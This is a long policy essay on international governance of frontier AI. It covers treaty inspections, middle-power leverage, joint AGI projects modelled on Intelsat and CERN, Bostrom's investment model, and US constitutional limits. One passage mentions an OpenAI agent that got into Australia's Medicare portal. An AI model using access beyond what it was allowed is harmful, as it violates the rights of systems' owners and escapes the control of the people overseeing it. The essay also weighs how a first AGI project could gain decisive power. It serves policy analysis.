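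Governments could fix this by separating inspections from penalties. The director-general could order a set number of inspections each year without a vote, while the Council kept control of sanctions. China could then veto a penalty, but other governments would know what inspectors had found, or that China had turned them away, and could impose their own sanctions. The United States and China might still object that inspectors could learn military secrets. The draft already allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which might make the rule easier to accept.

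### Leaving or changing the treaty

A member could leave the draft treaty on 12 months' notice, four times as long as the NPT requires. Before leaving, it would have to disable its covered chips or move them to a place the Council had approved. This is meant to prevent a state from building up its strength inside the treaty and then leaving, as North Korea did with the NPT. But it would also discourage countries from joining. To leave, the United States would have to disable the chips in its data centres or get China's approval for where to send them.

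MIRI also suggests stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. A government would have to trust that neither its rival nor a hacker would use them during an unrelated crisis. Governments are more likely to agree to a rule that requires a departing state only to return imported chips and accept inspections for a limited time.

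The treaty would also need frequent changes as training methods improved. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a more equal way to make them than the two-member Council. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals they already control by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries. The change then binds every member without further ratification. An AI treaty could use this method for its training limits, though the United States and China would have to accept new limits even if they had voted against them.

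### Using markets and chips as leverage

Countries that want stricter rules can act without waiting for an agency. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in Project Syndicate that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), these would include testing before release and independent audits. The group could include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU countries. Its members would also share testing facilities, set up a common incident-reporting system, and agree on limits that no developer may cross, with the agreement due in time for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

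PYMNTS reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and creating an international AI agency. If this refers to the Finland–Norway declaration, the report probably overstates the leaders' support for a new agency.

Market access is most useful for enforcing demands that cost a developer much less than the market is worth. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in these countries. It would probably spend $100 million on tests and audits to protect $5 billion in sales. A demand to delay its best model by six months would be harder to enforce this way, because a rival that ignored the demand might take the company's customers everywhere else.

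The group's condition should also apply to all of a company's frontier models, including unreleased ones, and not only to those sold in the group's markets. Otherwise, a developer could submit a weaker model for testing while using a more dangerous one internally. Even this broader condition would not affect a military project with nothing to sell.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it unrealistic for middle powers to pursue leverage and global governance, and wants safety advocates in these countries to help them use AI well instead. But he acknowledges that companies would find it hard to develop wholly separate products for a large market. This supports LaForge and Orr's proposal, because a company that cannot make a separate version has to apply the group's rules more widely.

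One country acting alone would have much less influence than a coalition. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, where an AI policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Brookings, a Washington think tank, thinks that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have substantial capital, industrial data and market power, and that their best opportunity is in robotics and industrial AI.

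The United States could respond with tariffs or by cutting off access to its models. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that worries about distillation, misuse and a shortage of computing power already give American developers and officials reasons to restrict foreign customers. It notes that when Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, none was outside the United States. Threatening to keep a model out of a market has little effect if the developer was not going to offer it there.

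#### Chip supply

Middle powers may have more influence over chips, because the Netherlands supplies essential chipmaking machines and South Korea supplies memory. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a deal in which these countries keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. The suppliers might worry that the United States would break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Forethought therefore suggests kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access to the AI, but only after governments fully recognise what is at stake.

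The United States would be very reluctant to give foreign governments that power. A threat to stop deliveries is more believable, but a stoppage would work slowly because chips already in data centres would keep running for years. South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military support. Chip suppliers are therefore better placed to enforce an agreement against smaller countries than to force one on the United States.

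### What other countries would gain

A country without a frontier developer has little to lose from a ban on large training runs. But it would benefit from the lower risk of disaster even if it stayed out of the agency, as long as the leading countries complied. To attract many members, the agency therefore has to offer benefits that outsiders cannot get.

The draft agreement mainly offers members the right to own large groups of AI chips and buy new ones. Non-members would normally be unable to buy these chips and could face Protective Actions if they tried to build superintelligence. This is a poor bargain for a country such as India, which hopes to develop its own models. India would get no vote, and it would give up large training runs and some research in exchange for chips it can largely buy already.

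Guaranteed access to models would be a better offer. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says the United States and China host about 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while all other countries released 13. It argues that middle powers should make guaranteed access their first aim. They can either depend on one of the two leaders, which might use that dependence to coerce them, or share the high cost of building their own models.

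A treaty could reduce the danger of depending on the leaders by requiring a government to give notice and reasons before cutting off members' access. In an emergency, the government could act first, and an independent panel would review the decision within days. Foreign customers had no such protection when the June 2026 directive cut them off from Anthropic's newest models.

Access to AI models alone would do little for a country with unreliable electricity and few engineers. Ho and colleagues suggest that their Frontier AI Collaborative could also support education, infrastructure and local companies, but they warn that the same models could help people cause harm. The agency could reduce this risk by letting members use models on monitored servers instead of giving them the weights, although members would then have to trust whoever ran the servers.

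The Montreal Protocol combined benefits and penalties of this kind. Richer members paid into a fund that helped developing countries replace the banned chemicals, while members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. AI would be harder to govern this way, because companies found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, but there is not yet a substitute for a more capable model. Still, a similar fund could pay for computing time, safety testing and training for local regulators, and a country that refused inspections could lose this support.

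## Frontier AI built jointly by several countries

A joint project would build frontier AI itself, unlike an international agency of the kind MIRI proposes, which would check what others build. The project would own the computers, train the model and decide who may use it, and its member governments would share the costs and profits. Those governments would therefore be regulating a developer they also owned. They would still need inspectors for other developers, because starting a joint project does not stop rivals from training their own models.

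### CERN and Intelsat

Most proposals for a joint project start from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites.

CERN shares research, and its separate legal personality allows it to own its accelerators. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires members to pay according to national income but gives each one vote in the governing council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and new programmes need two-thirds, and admitting another country needs unanimity.

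CERN's rules suit physics better than AI. Its founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to make its results generally available, which for an AI project could mean publishing the model's weights. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a "CERN for AGI" would struggle to prevent espionage if it drew staff from all over the world, some of them with diplomatic protection.

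Intelsat sold satellite communications services. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 under an interim treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid, and their votes matched their shares. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system.

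The United States held a majority, so it could win ordinary votes alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by 12.5 percentage points, so the Americans needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them.

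Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States began with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent. New members could take at most 17 percent, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so a floor of 50.5 percent implies a starting share of about 61 percent.

The founders hoped to replace the interim treaty by January 1970, but its successor, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. It made Intelsat the owner of the satellites, created an assembly in which each state had one vote, and capped any board member's voting share at 40 percent. A major board decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors,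 or the support of all but three governors. The United States could no longer win a major vote alone, and it could not block one that nearly every other governor supported.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The Soviet Union launched a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

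Forethought concludes from the history of Intelsat, the international satellite organization, that a country with a clear technical lead may still choose to share control. But the American government had particular reasons to share control of Intelsat. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly. Military forces also kept separate satellites for their own use, whereas a government could not so easily separate the civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that weighted voting can work, but weaker evidence that the United States would share its most powerful AI.

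### Forethought's joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". It defines AGI as AI that matches people at their work and costs less than they do. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would lead the project, as it would in Belfield's allied partnership.

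Other countries, including China, could join by investing. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese participation more likely.

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages; companies get no votes |

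Votes are based on ownership, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting what its model constitution may contain, deploying a model and releasing its weights. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

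The omission could give the United States complete control. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The American 52 percent would then hold 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to take major decisions alone. The United States would need a partner only if other countries bought more than 1 percent of the project.

Even with the founders' condition, no major decision could pass without the United States, because everyone else would hold at most 48 percent of the vote. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so the other members could not penalise the United States for breaking it without its consent. MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness.

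#### Control of the weights

Forethought's stronger checks on the United States are physical. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to cooperate to unlock them. *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this in its footnotes.

The simplest version of the method lets any two countries recover the key. The key is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country receives one other point on that line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one country alone learns nothing about the key, but two countries can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. To require six countries, the project would use a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. The five English-speaking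 founders could not then unlock the weights by themselves, and any four founders could prevent the others from doing so.

This protects a stored model much better than a running one. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to use them, and half the project's computing power would be in the United States. American officials who took over a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the weights without asking anyone for a key.

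The founders would therefore also have kill switches for the data centres. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse these, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Bostrom describes a shutdown mechanism that no country could trigger alone. Data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending a coded message. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed messages from four of them, six countries would have to withhold theirs to cause a shutdown. This would prevent one nervous or hacked government from stopping everything, but would also make it harder to stop the host country in time.

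#### Developers outside the project

Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations outside the project, unless the project approved them and checked that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. This limit is ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, and the project could change it as training methods improved.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise do. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the lead would be worth having because the project could then slow down at the most dangerous point. This is a gamble, since the larger runs would speed up AI immediately, while the later slowdown would depend on governments choosing it.

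Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they respected the training limit and did not attack members. They would get a share of the profits, limited access to models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought expects the United States to join to get help with costs, talent and chip supplies. US allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. Forethought admits that such threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. It calls the proposal a work in progress. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might make AI safe enough.

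### Whether the first AGI project could become a world government

The case for sharing control rests largely on an argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026):

1. The first project to build AGI decides what rules the AI follows, and the project's board has the final say over them.
2. AGI speeds up research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives the project an economic and military lead that nobody can overcome, unless others act quickly.
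4. The project can then decide what happens to the rest of the world, including whether to give power back.

Forethought considers this a serious possibility but does not predict it. The third step is the most doubtful. Software may improve in weeks, but factories, power stations and armies usually take longer to build, and other governments could see this happening. A nuclear-armed country could also threaten the project before its lead became decisive. The risk is greater if the AI can win by hacking or persuasion, which need less equipment.

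Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than any other developer to become a world government, because the company's own government could take it over. But Forethought expects such a takeover to be hasty and to exclude other countries, so it would prefer that governments plan a joint project in advance.

Sharing control makes it less likely that one person will rule the project, but it might also worsen the danger by making the project more able to dominate everyone else. Forethought notes that a group of governments would have more military power than one and could control the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would find it harder to resist. The ban on rival training would widen the project's lead further.

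#### Why Forethought prefers democracies

Forethought argues that democracies should govern the project because few of their leaders want to become dictators and each would insist on protection against the others. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 percent agreed.

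It also argues that moving from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger. Moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion makes it only about ten times larger. This is a good argument against a dictator, but it does little to justify leaving people out. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of the world's population, and the other 91 percent could lose a great deal if the founders ignored them.

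Forethought would fix each country's voting weight in advance. If votes followed population, a country might gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could eventually become very unfair too.

#### A temporary arrangement

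For this reason, Forethought wants the first treaty to be temporary. Governments would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They could then use advanced AI to help design something better.

The draft does not specify what would happen if members missed the deadline. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until its members replaced them, three years late. With Intelsat, everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. If AGI made the United States stronger each year, it would have less reason to accept a smaller share of votes. A treaty could keep delay from helping the strongest member by automatically cutting the American share to 40 percent on the deadline. Allies would still need some way to make the United States obey the new rule.

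### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom would leave AI development to companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop a dangerous product or training run. It would also promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom does not say whether there should be one leading company or several.

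Bostrom expects investors to protect the arrangement. American politicians and business leaders who owned shares would resist a government takeover, and a Chinese investor would gain something if an American company succeeded. Data centres in several countries would also make a takeover harder. He admits that owning shares would not persuade today's China to give up its own AI development, but thinks it might make the race less urgent.

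Wide ownership would not necessarily mean wide control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The second and third could be limited to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and some of the third could go to the company's founders and other important parties. If 90 percent of the shares were in the first class, 9 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, owners of the third class would have about 85 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely spread, but his model does not guarantee that they would be.

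He also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96 worldwide, compared with an estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of company shares.

Bostrom does not make the same comparison for a joint project. If the nine founders kept 90 percent of Forethought's project, divided that share in the proposed proportions, and each split its part equally among its citizens, the score would be roughly 0.83. A joint project could therefore spread the gains more evenly than the stock market does, although governments might not pass them on to their citizens.

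### Comparing the two models

| Question | Forethought's joint project | Bostrom's investment model |
|---|---|---|
| How soon could it start? | After governments sign a treaty and find the money | Almost at once, using existing companies |
| Why would others take part? | Votes, profits and access to chips | Profits and shareholder votes |
| Who has little influence? | Countries outside the founding group | People and countries with little to invest |
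| Who might take control? | The American government | The host government, or whoever holds the strongest shares |

Bostrom's model would clearly be faster to set up, because Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public and governments could add treaties later. Intelsat's founders reached an agreement only two years after the American law that began the process, but the United States was so far ahead that its allies had little power to hold out for better terms. Those allies have more bargaining power over AI because of their role in the chip supply, so negotiations could take longer.

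The investment model protects a country's money better than its access to the technology. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have restored service to the foreign customers cut off by the June 2026 directive. A joint project could instead give members a contractual right to use its models, although the host country might break the contract in a crisis.

Neither Forethought's project nor Bostrom's model offers much to a large country such as India. If every country were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9 percent of Forethought's project for free. A seat on the board requires an investment of more than 1 percent, so India would have to pay for one. Under Bostrom's model, India's government could also buy shares, but the host country would still write the rules. In both cases, China would have strong reasons to keep a rival project, as the Soviet Union did with satellites.

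### Whether several governments would check one another

Suppose each of the nine founding countries has a 10 percent chance of coming under an authoritarian leader in the next decade. A project controlled by one of them would face that same 10 percent risk. If misusing the AI required six governments to agree, and the countries' risks were independent, the chance that at least six would have authoritarian leaders would be about 1 in 16,000.

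The risks are not independent, because a war or a financial crisis could push many democracies in the same direction. If there were a 5 percent chance of a crisis that made all nine governments willing to misuse the AI, the risk would be at least 5 percent, however many had to agree. The calculation also assumes that misuse really requires six governments to agree. If American officials could seize the data centres and copy the weights, the risk would return to about 10 percent.

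Governments might also misuse the project without becoming dictatorships. All nine governments could want better surveillance, and each could tell its voters that the others had insisted on it. Voters in one country could replace only their own representative, and a citizen might have nowhere to sue, since international bodies usually have immunity in national courts.

Requiring more governments to agree makes misuse harder but also slows urgent decisions. Four founders could block a model's release under Forethought's main proposal. Delaying a release is fairly safe, but it would be dangerous if the same four could block the withdrawal of a harmful model. The project should therefore need broad agreement to proceed but only a few votes to pause. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds vote on a general safety policy for development, but does not give a minority the power to stop a training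 run.

Several governments can check one another better than one government can check itself if the host cannot run the model without the others. Forethought's voting rules alone do not prevent the host from doing so. The split weights and kill switches might, but they are the parts the United States is most likely to reject.

A joint project would also remove checks that come from competition. Customers could not move to another frontier developer, and researchers who resigned in protest would have fewer places to continue their work. Bostrom's version with one leading company has the same drawback, but his version with several companies keeps more of these checks. Forethought's project could hire two companies to build separate models and test each other's work. But both would answer to the same board, so neither could refuse its demands as freely as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's.

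## National constitutions and the law that binds international bodies

A government can join an AI treaty, agency or joint project only by using the powers its constitution gives it. The constitution determines who must approve the agreement and which commitments the government can carry out at home. It constrains any new body the agreement creates much less, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts.

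### What the United States can promise

Under the US Constitution, the president makes treaties, but two-thirds of the senators present must agree. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Two years later it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, which 48 senators supported.

Instead of treaties, presidents often use executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without a two-thirds Senate vote. Some rest on a statute that both houses pass by ordinary majorities, and others on the president's own powers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline by executive agreement in 1963, and a president could do the same for the AI hotline agreed with China in September 2026. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that such emergency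 safeguards may be the minimum that rival governments can agree on.

A president's signature alone would not be enough to limit AI training. An arms control statute bars officials from promising to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI model is an armament, but the president would need a statute either way to stop private companies from training one.

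Even a treaty that the Senate has approved may not change domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention creates duties only for states, so Congress had to pass an implementing act before prosecutors could charge anyone with breaking the ban. It did so in October 1998, almost 18 months after the United States ratified the convention. A similar delay would be long for an AI treaty, since developers can train a new frontier model in a few months.

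Later changes to a treaty raise the same problem. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that decisions about a pesticide by the Montreal Protocol's members were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges doubted that Congress could let an international body make American law. If an international AI agency lowered its training limit, an American regulator would therefore have to adopt the new limit using powers Congress had already given it.

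#### Three cases on the treaty power

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) concerned migratory birds. Lower courts had ruled that Congress lacked the power to regulate hunting them, so the federal government made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. Missouri objected that the law invaded state powers. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress may pass any law necessary and proper to carry out a valid treaty.

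A treaty can therefore extend federal power over the states, but it cannot remove people's rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that an American military court had acted unconstitutionally when it tried Clarice Covert without a jury, under an executive agreement with Britain. She had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of the six justices in the majority, said that no agreement with another country could free the government from the Constitution. The other two ruled for her because she had faced the death penalty. Under Black's view, which courts have since accepted, a ban on publishing AI research would face the same First Amendment test whether it came from Congress alone or from a treaty with China.

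The U.S. Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her friend was pregnant by Bond's husband, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

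The Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts held that Congress had not clearly meant the chemical weapons act to cover a local assault, so the Court did not need to decide whether Congress had the power to cover it. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the act plainly did cover it and was therefore unconstitutional. He argued that Congress may help the president make treaties, for instance by paying negotiators, but gains no new power to implement them. Otherwise, he warned, the federal government could ban guns near schools by signing a treaty with Latvia, even though the Court had said such a ban was beyond Congress's power.

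According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, only Justice Clarence Thomas joined Scalia on that point, and only three justices would have enforced limits on the treaty power itself. *Holland* therefore remains the law. An AI treaty might not need *Holland*, because Congress can also regulate interstate commerce, and training a model to sell across the country is commercial activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that the commerce power was not before the Court in Bond's case.

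*Bond* matters more for how Congress would write an AI law. A court might refuse to apply a general ban on building AI with dangerous abilities to a student who fine-tunes a small model at home, so Congress would have to state clearly whether the ban covers such people.

### An inspector at the door

Suppose Congress implements an AI treaty by copying the inspection rules for chemical plants, and an international inspector asks to enter a private data centre in Ohio. The owner refuses. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, this is what would follow:

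1. Federal officials must ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason".
2. The officials can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present.
3. For a routine inspection, they need an administrative warrant. They must show that the site is one the treaty covers and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. They do not have to suspect the owner of anything, and the judge must issue the warrant promptly.
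4. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, they need a criminal search warrant. This requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has broken the implementing act, and a specific description of the place and the items to search for.
5. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

The inspector has no power to force entry, so entry depends on whether the American government goes to court. Congress could not easily drop the warrant requirement. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, requires a warrant even for workplace safety inspections if the owner objects. The Court makes exceptions for a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as gun dealing, but AI has no such history.

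A challenge inspection would be the hardest to arrange. If China accused the Ohio company of a forbidden training run, the Justice Department would have to use China's evidence to seek a warrant against an American business. High electricity use would probably not amount to probable cause, because ordinary commercial computing looks much the same. If the judge denied the warrant, the inspectors could not enter, even though no American official had tried to cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this by requiring a state to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on searches and property. China might see the same clause in an AI treaty as a loophole, but the United States could not sign in good faith without one.

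Routine inspections fit the Constitution better, which is another reason for an AI agency to choose some sites by a neutral method every year. But they would have to be more frequent than inspections of chemical plants, most of which the rules limit to two routine inspections per calendar year. If a forbidden training run takes 100 days, two visits on random days have only about a 47 percent chance of catching it in progress.

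MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would avoid that gap by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first. A warrant with a start and end date is poorly suited to continuing access. Congress could instead require the owner of a large data centre to accept permanent inspectors as a condition of operating it. The owner might argue in court that the government was making it give up a constitutional right in return for a permit.

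#### Trade secrets, weights and classified work

The chemical rules bar inspectors from research data, pricing and personnel files unless the convention requires access to them. This hardly hinders the inspection of a chemical plant. At an AI company, however, research data includes the training code and the records of experiments, which may be the only evidence of what the chips were doing. An AI treaty would have to list the records that inspectors may see, because simply copying the chemical exclusion would defeat the inspection.

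Title 22 also bars inspectors from sending chemical samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Congress could apply the same rule to model weights, requiring inspectors to test a model, or repeat part of its training, on computers inside the country. If an inspector leaked the weights anyway, the developer could sue the American government, as the 1998 act allows when international inspectors take property or commit other wrongs during an inspection. Money would be a poor remedy because nobody could recall the copies, but the risk of paying very large damages would give officials a reason to supervise inspectors closely.

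Classified work is the largest gap. US law lets the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that he decides could threaten national security, although the convention contains no such right. If an AI law had the same exception, a president could keep inspectors out of a military project that was breaking the treaty. China would surely claim an equal right. The Constitution does not require this exception, because the government needs no warrant to open its own data centre. A better rule would let officials protect secrets by offering a less intrusive check, such as hashes of the data that enters and leaves, but would not let them refuse every check.

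### What international law already requires

States have some duties towards one another even without an AI treaty. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to technology executives' warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, who was the State Department's legal adviser under President Barack Obama, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers who publish statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement and that the group plans to take up AI.

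An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that most international law is general enough to cover new technology such as AI without amendment. It cites the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which has held that the ban on the use of force applies to every kind of weapon. According to another Just Security article, on AI agents, states may not use agents to violate another country's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs, for example by disrupting an election. States also arguably have to take care that agents developed or deployed on their territory do not harm people elsewhere.

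The duty of care, which lawyers call due diligence, requires reasonable effort but doesn't require success. In 2025, the International Court of Justice applied it to climate change and held that states must use all the means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm. After an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, Australia could have argued that the United States had failed to take reasonable steps to control a risk it knew about. The United States could have answered that no treaty or settled practice establishes which steps are reasonable for AI.

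Luo (2026) proposes that states meet this duty by regulating companies that provide computing power and cloud services, because they can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. A provider's obligations would grow with the severity and likelihood of the harm and with the provider's knowledge and control. Luo does not claim that international law binds these companies directly, so providers in a state that passed no such law would have no duty to act.

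Enforcement is also weak. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Due diligence is therefore more useful as a negotiating standard than as an obligation Australia could enforce in court. It also applies to states, so it leaves open what law would bind an international agency or a joint project.

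### Immunity in national courts

Governments give international organisations immunity so that no single member's courts can control a body that belongs to all of them. Without immunity, an American or Chinese judge could order an international AI agency to stop inspecting companies in the judge's own country. But immunity may also leave people harmed by the organisation with nowhere to sue.

In the United States, a 1945 statute gives designated international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued the part of the World Bank that finances private companies over a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, for which it had lent $450 million. They said the plant had polluted the air and destroyed fish stocks. The corporation's internal ombudsman had criticised its supervision of the project but could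 not order compensation.

The Supreme Court ruled for the villagers, seven to one. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but Congress has since allowed people to sue them over commercial activity. Roberts held that the immunity of international organisations had narrowed in the same way. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, feared that lawsuits would discourage organisations from doing useful but risky work. The villagers later lost because lower courts found that their case was mainly about conduct in India rather than the United States.

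*Jam* would do little to expose an inspection agency to lawsuits, since inspecting is a governmental activity. A joint project that sold access to its model would be easier to sue, especially if it ran the model in American data centres. However, Roberts noted that member states can specify a different level of immunity in an organisation's founding treaty, so the governments behind a joint project could restore full immunity before anyone could sue.

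### The European demand for equivalent protection

European courts have asked what a person gets in return for losing access to a national court. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked for years through outside firms at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt. When the work ended, they claimed that German law had made them employees of the agency. German courts refused to hear the claim because the agency had immunity.

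In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the two men's right to a court. It said states could not escape their human rights duties by handing a task to an international organisation, so it considered whether the men had a reasonable alternative to suing the European Space Agency in German courts. It found that they did, because the agency had its own appeals board and they could also sue the firms that had hired them out.

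The principle has limits. In 2013, the same court upheld the UN's immunity from a lawsuit by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica in 1995, although the relatives had no other way to sue the UN. It gave weight to the UN's role in keeping the peace. An AI agency that acted for the Security Council could expect similar treatment.

German judges took a firmer line with the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. A company had lost a deposit under Community rules on exporting maize products and claimed that this violated its basic rights. In 1974, the Constitutional Court held that it would check Community law against the German constitution as long as ("*solange*") the Community had no comparable list of rights. In 1986, after the Community's own court had developed comparable protection for rights, the German court held that it would stop checking as long as that protection lasted.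 Lawyers call these decisions *Solange I* and *Solange II*.

In *Kadi*, the European Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the UN. In October 2001, a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, as the Security Council required. Nobody told him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2008, the court annulled the EU's measure against him because it violated his rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property. The judges had no power over the Security Council, but they could strike down the European law that carried out its decision.

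This pressure changed the UN's procedure. In 2009, the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from people on the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. The UN removed Kadi in 2012, eleven years after listing him.

*Kadi* would help a European company that an AI agency had barred from buying chips, since EU law would have to put the ban into effect. It would not help if the agency acted without any European measure, for example by switching off the company's chips remotely.

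### How a joint project could escape constitutional review

Suppose a federal department runs a frontier model and cuts off a journalist's access because of her politics. She can sue the responsible officials under the First Amendment. If a joint project of nine governments makes the same decision, she first has to overcome the project's immunity. If it had no immunity, an American court would still probably treat a project created by treaty as separate from the US government, and so not bound by the First Amendment, even if the United States held 52 percent of the votes.

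She could still sue the American officials who took part, because under *Reid* an agreement with other countries does not release them from the Constitution. But she would have to show that they, rather than officials from the other eight countries, caused the decision. The project's records might be secret, and its archives would normally be as immune as the project itself.

A German journalist would be somewhat better off. The Constitutional Court could review whether the project protected rights as well as German law does and, if it did not, forbid German officials to help carry out the project's decisions. Such a ruling would put pressure on the other members, as *Kadi* did on the UN, but it would not restore her access to the model.

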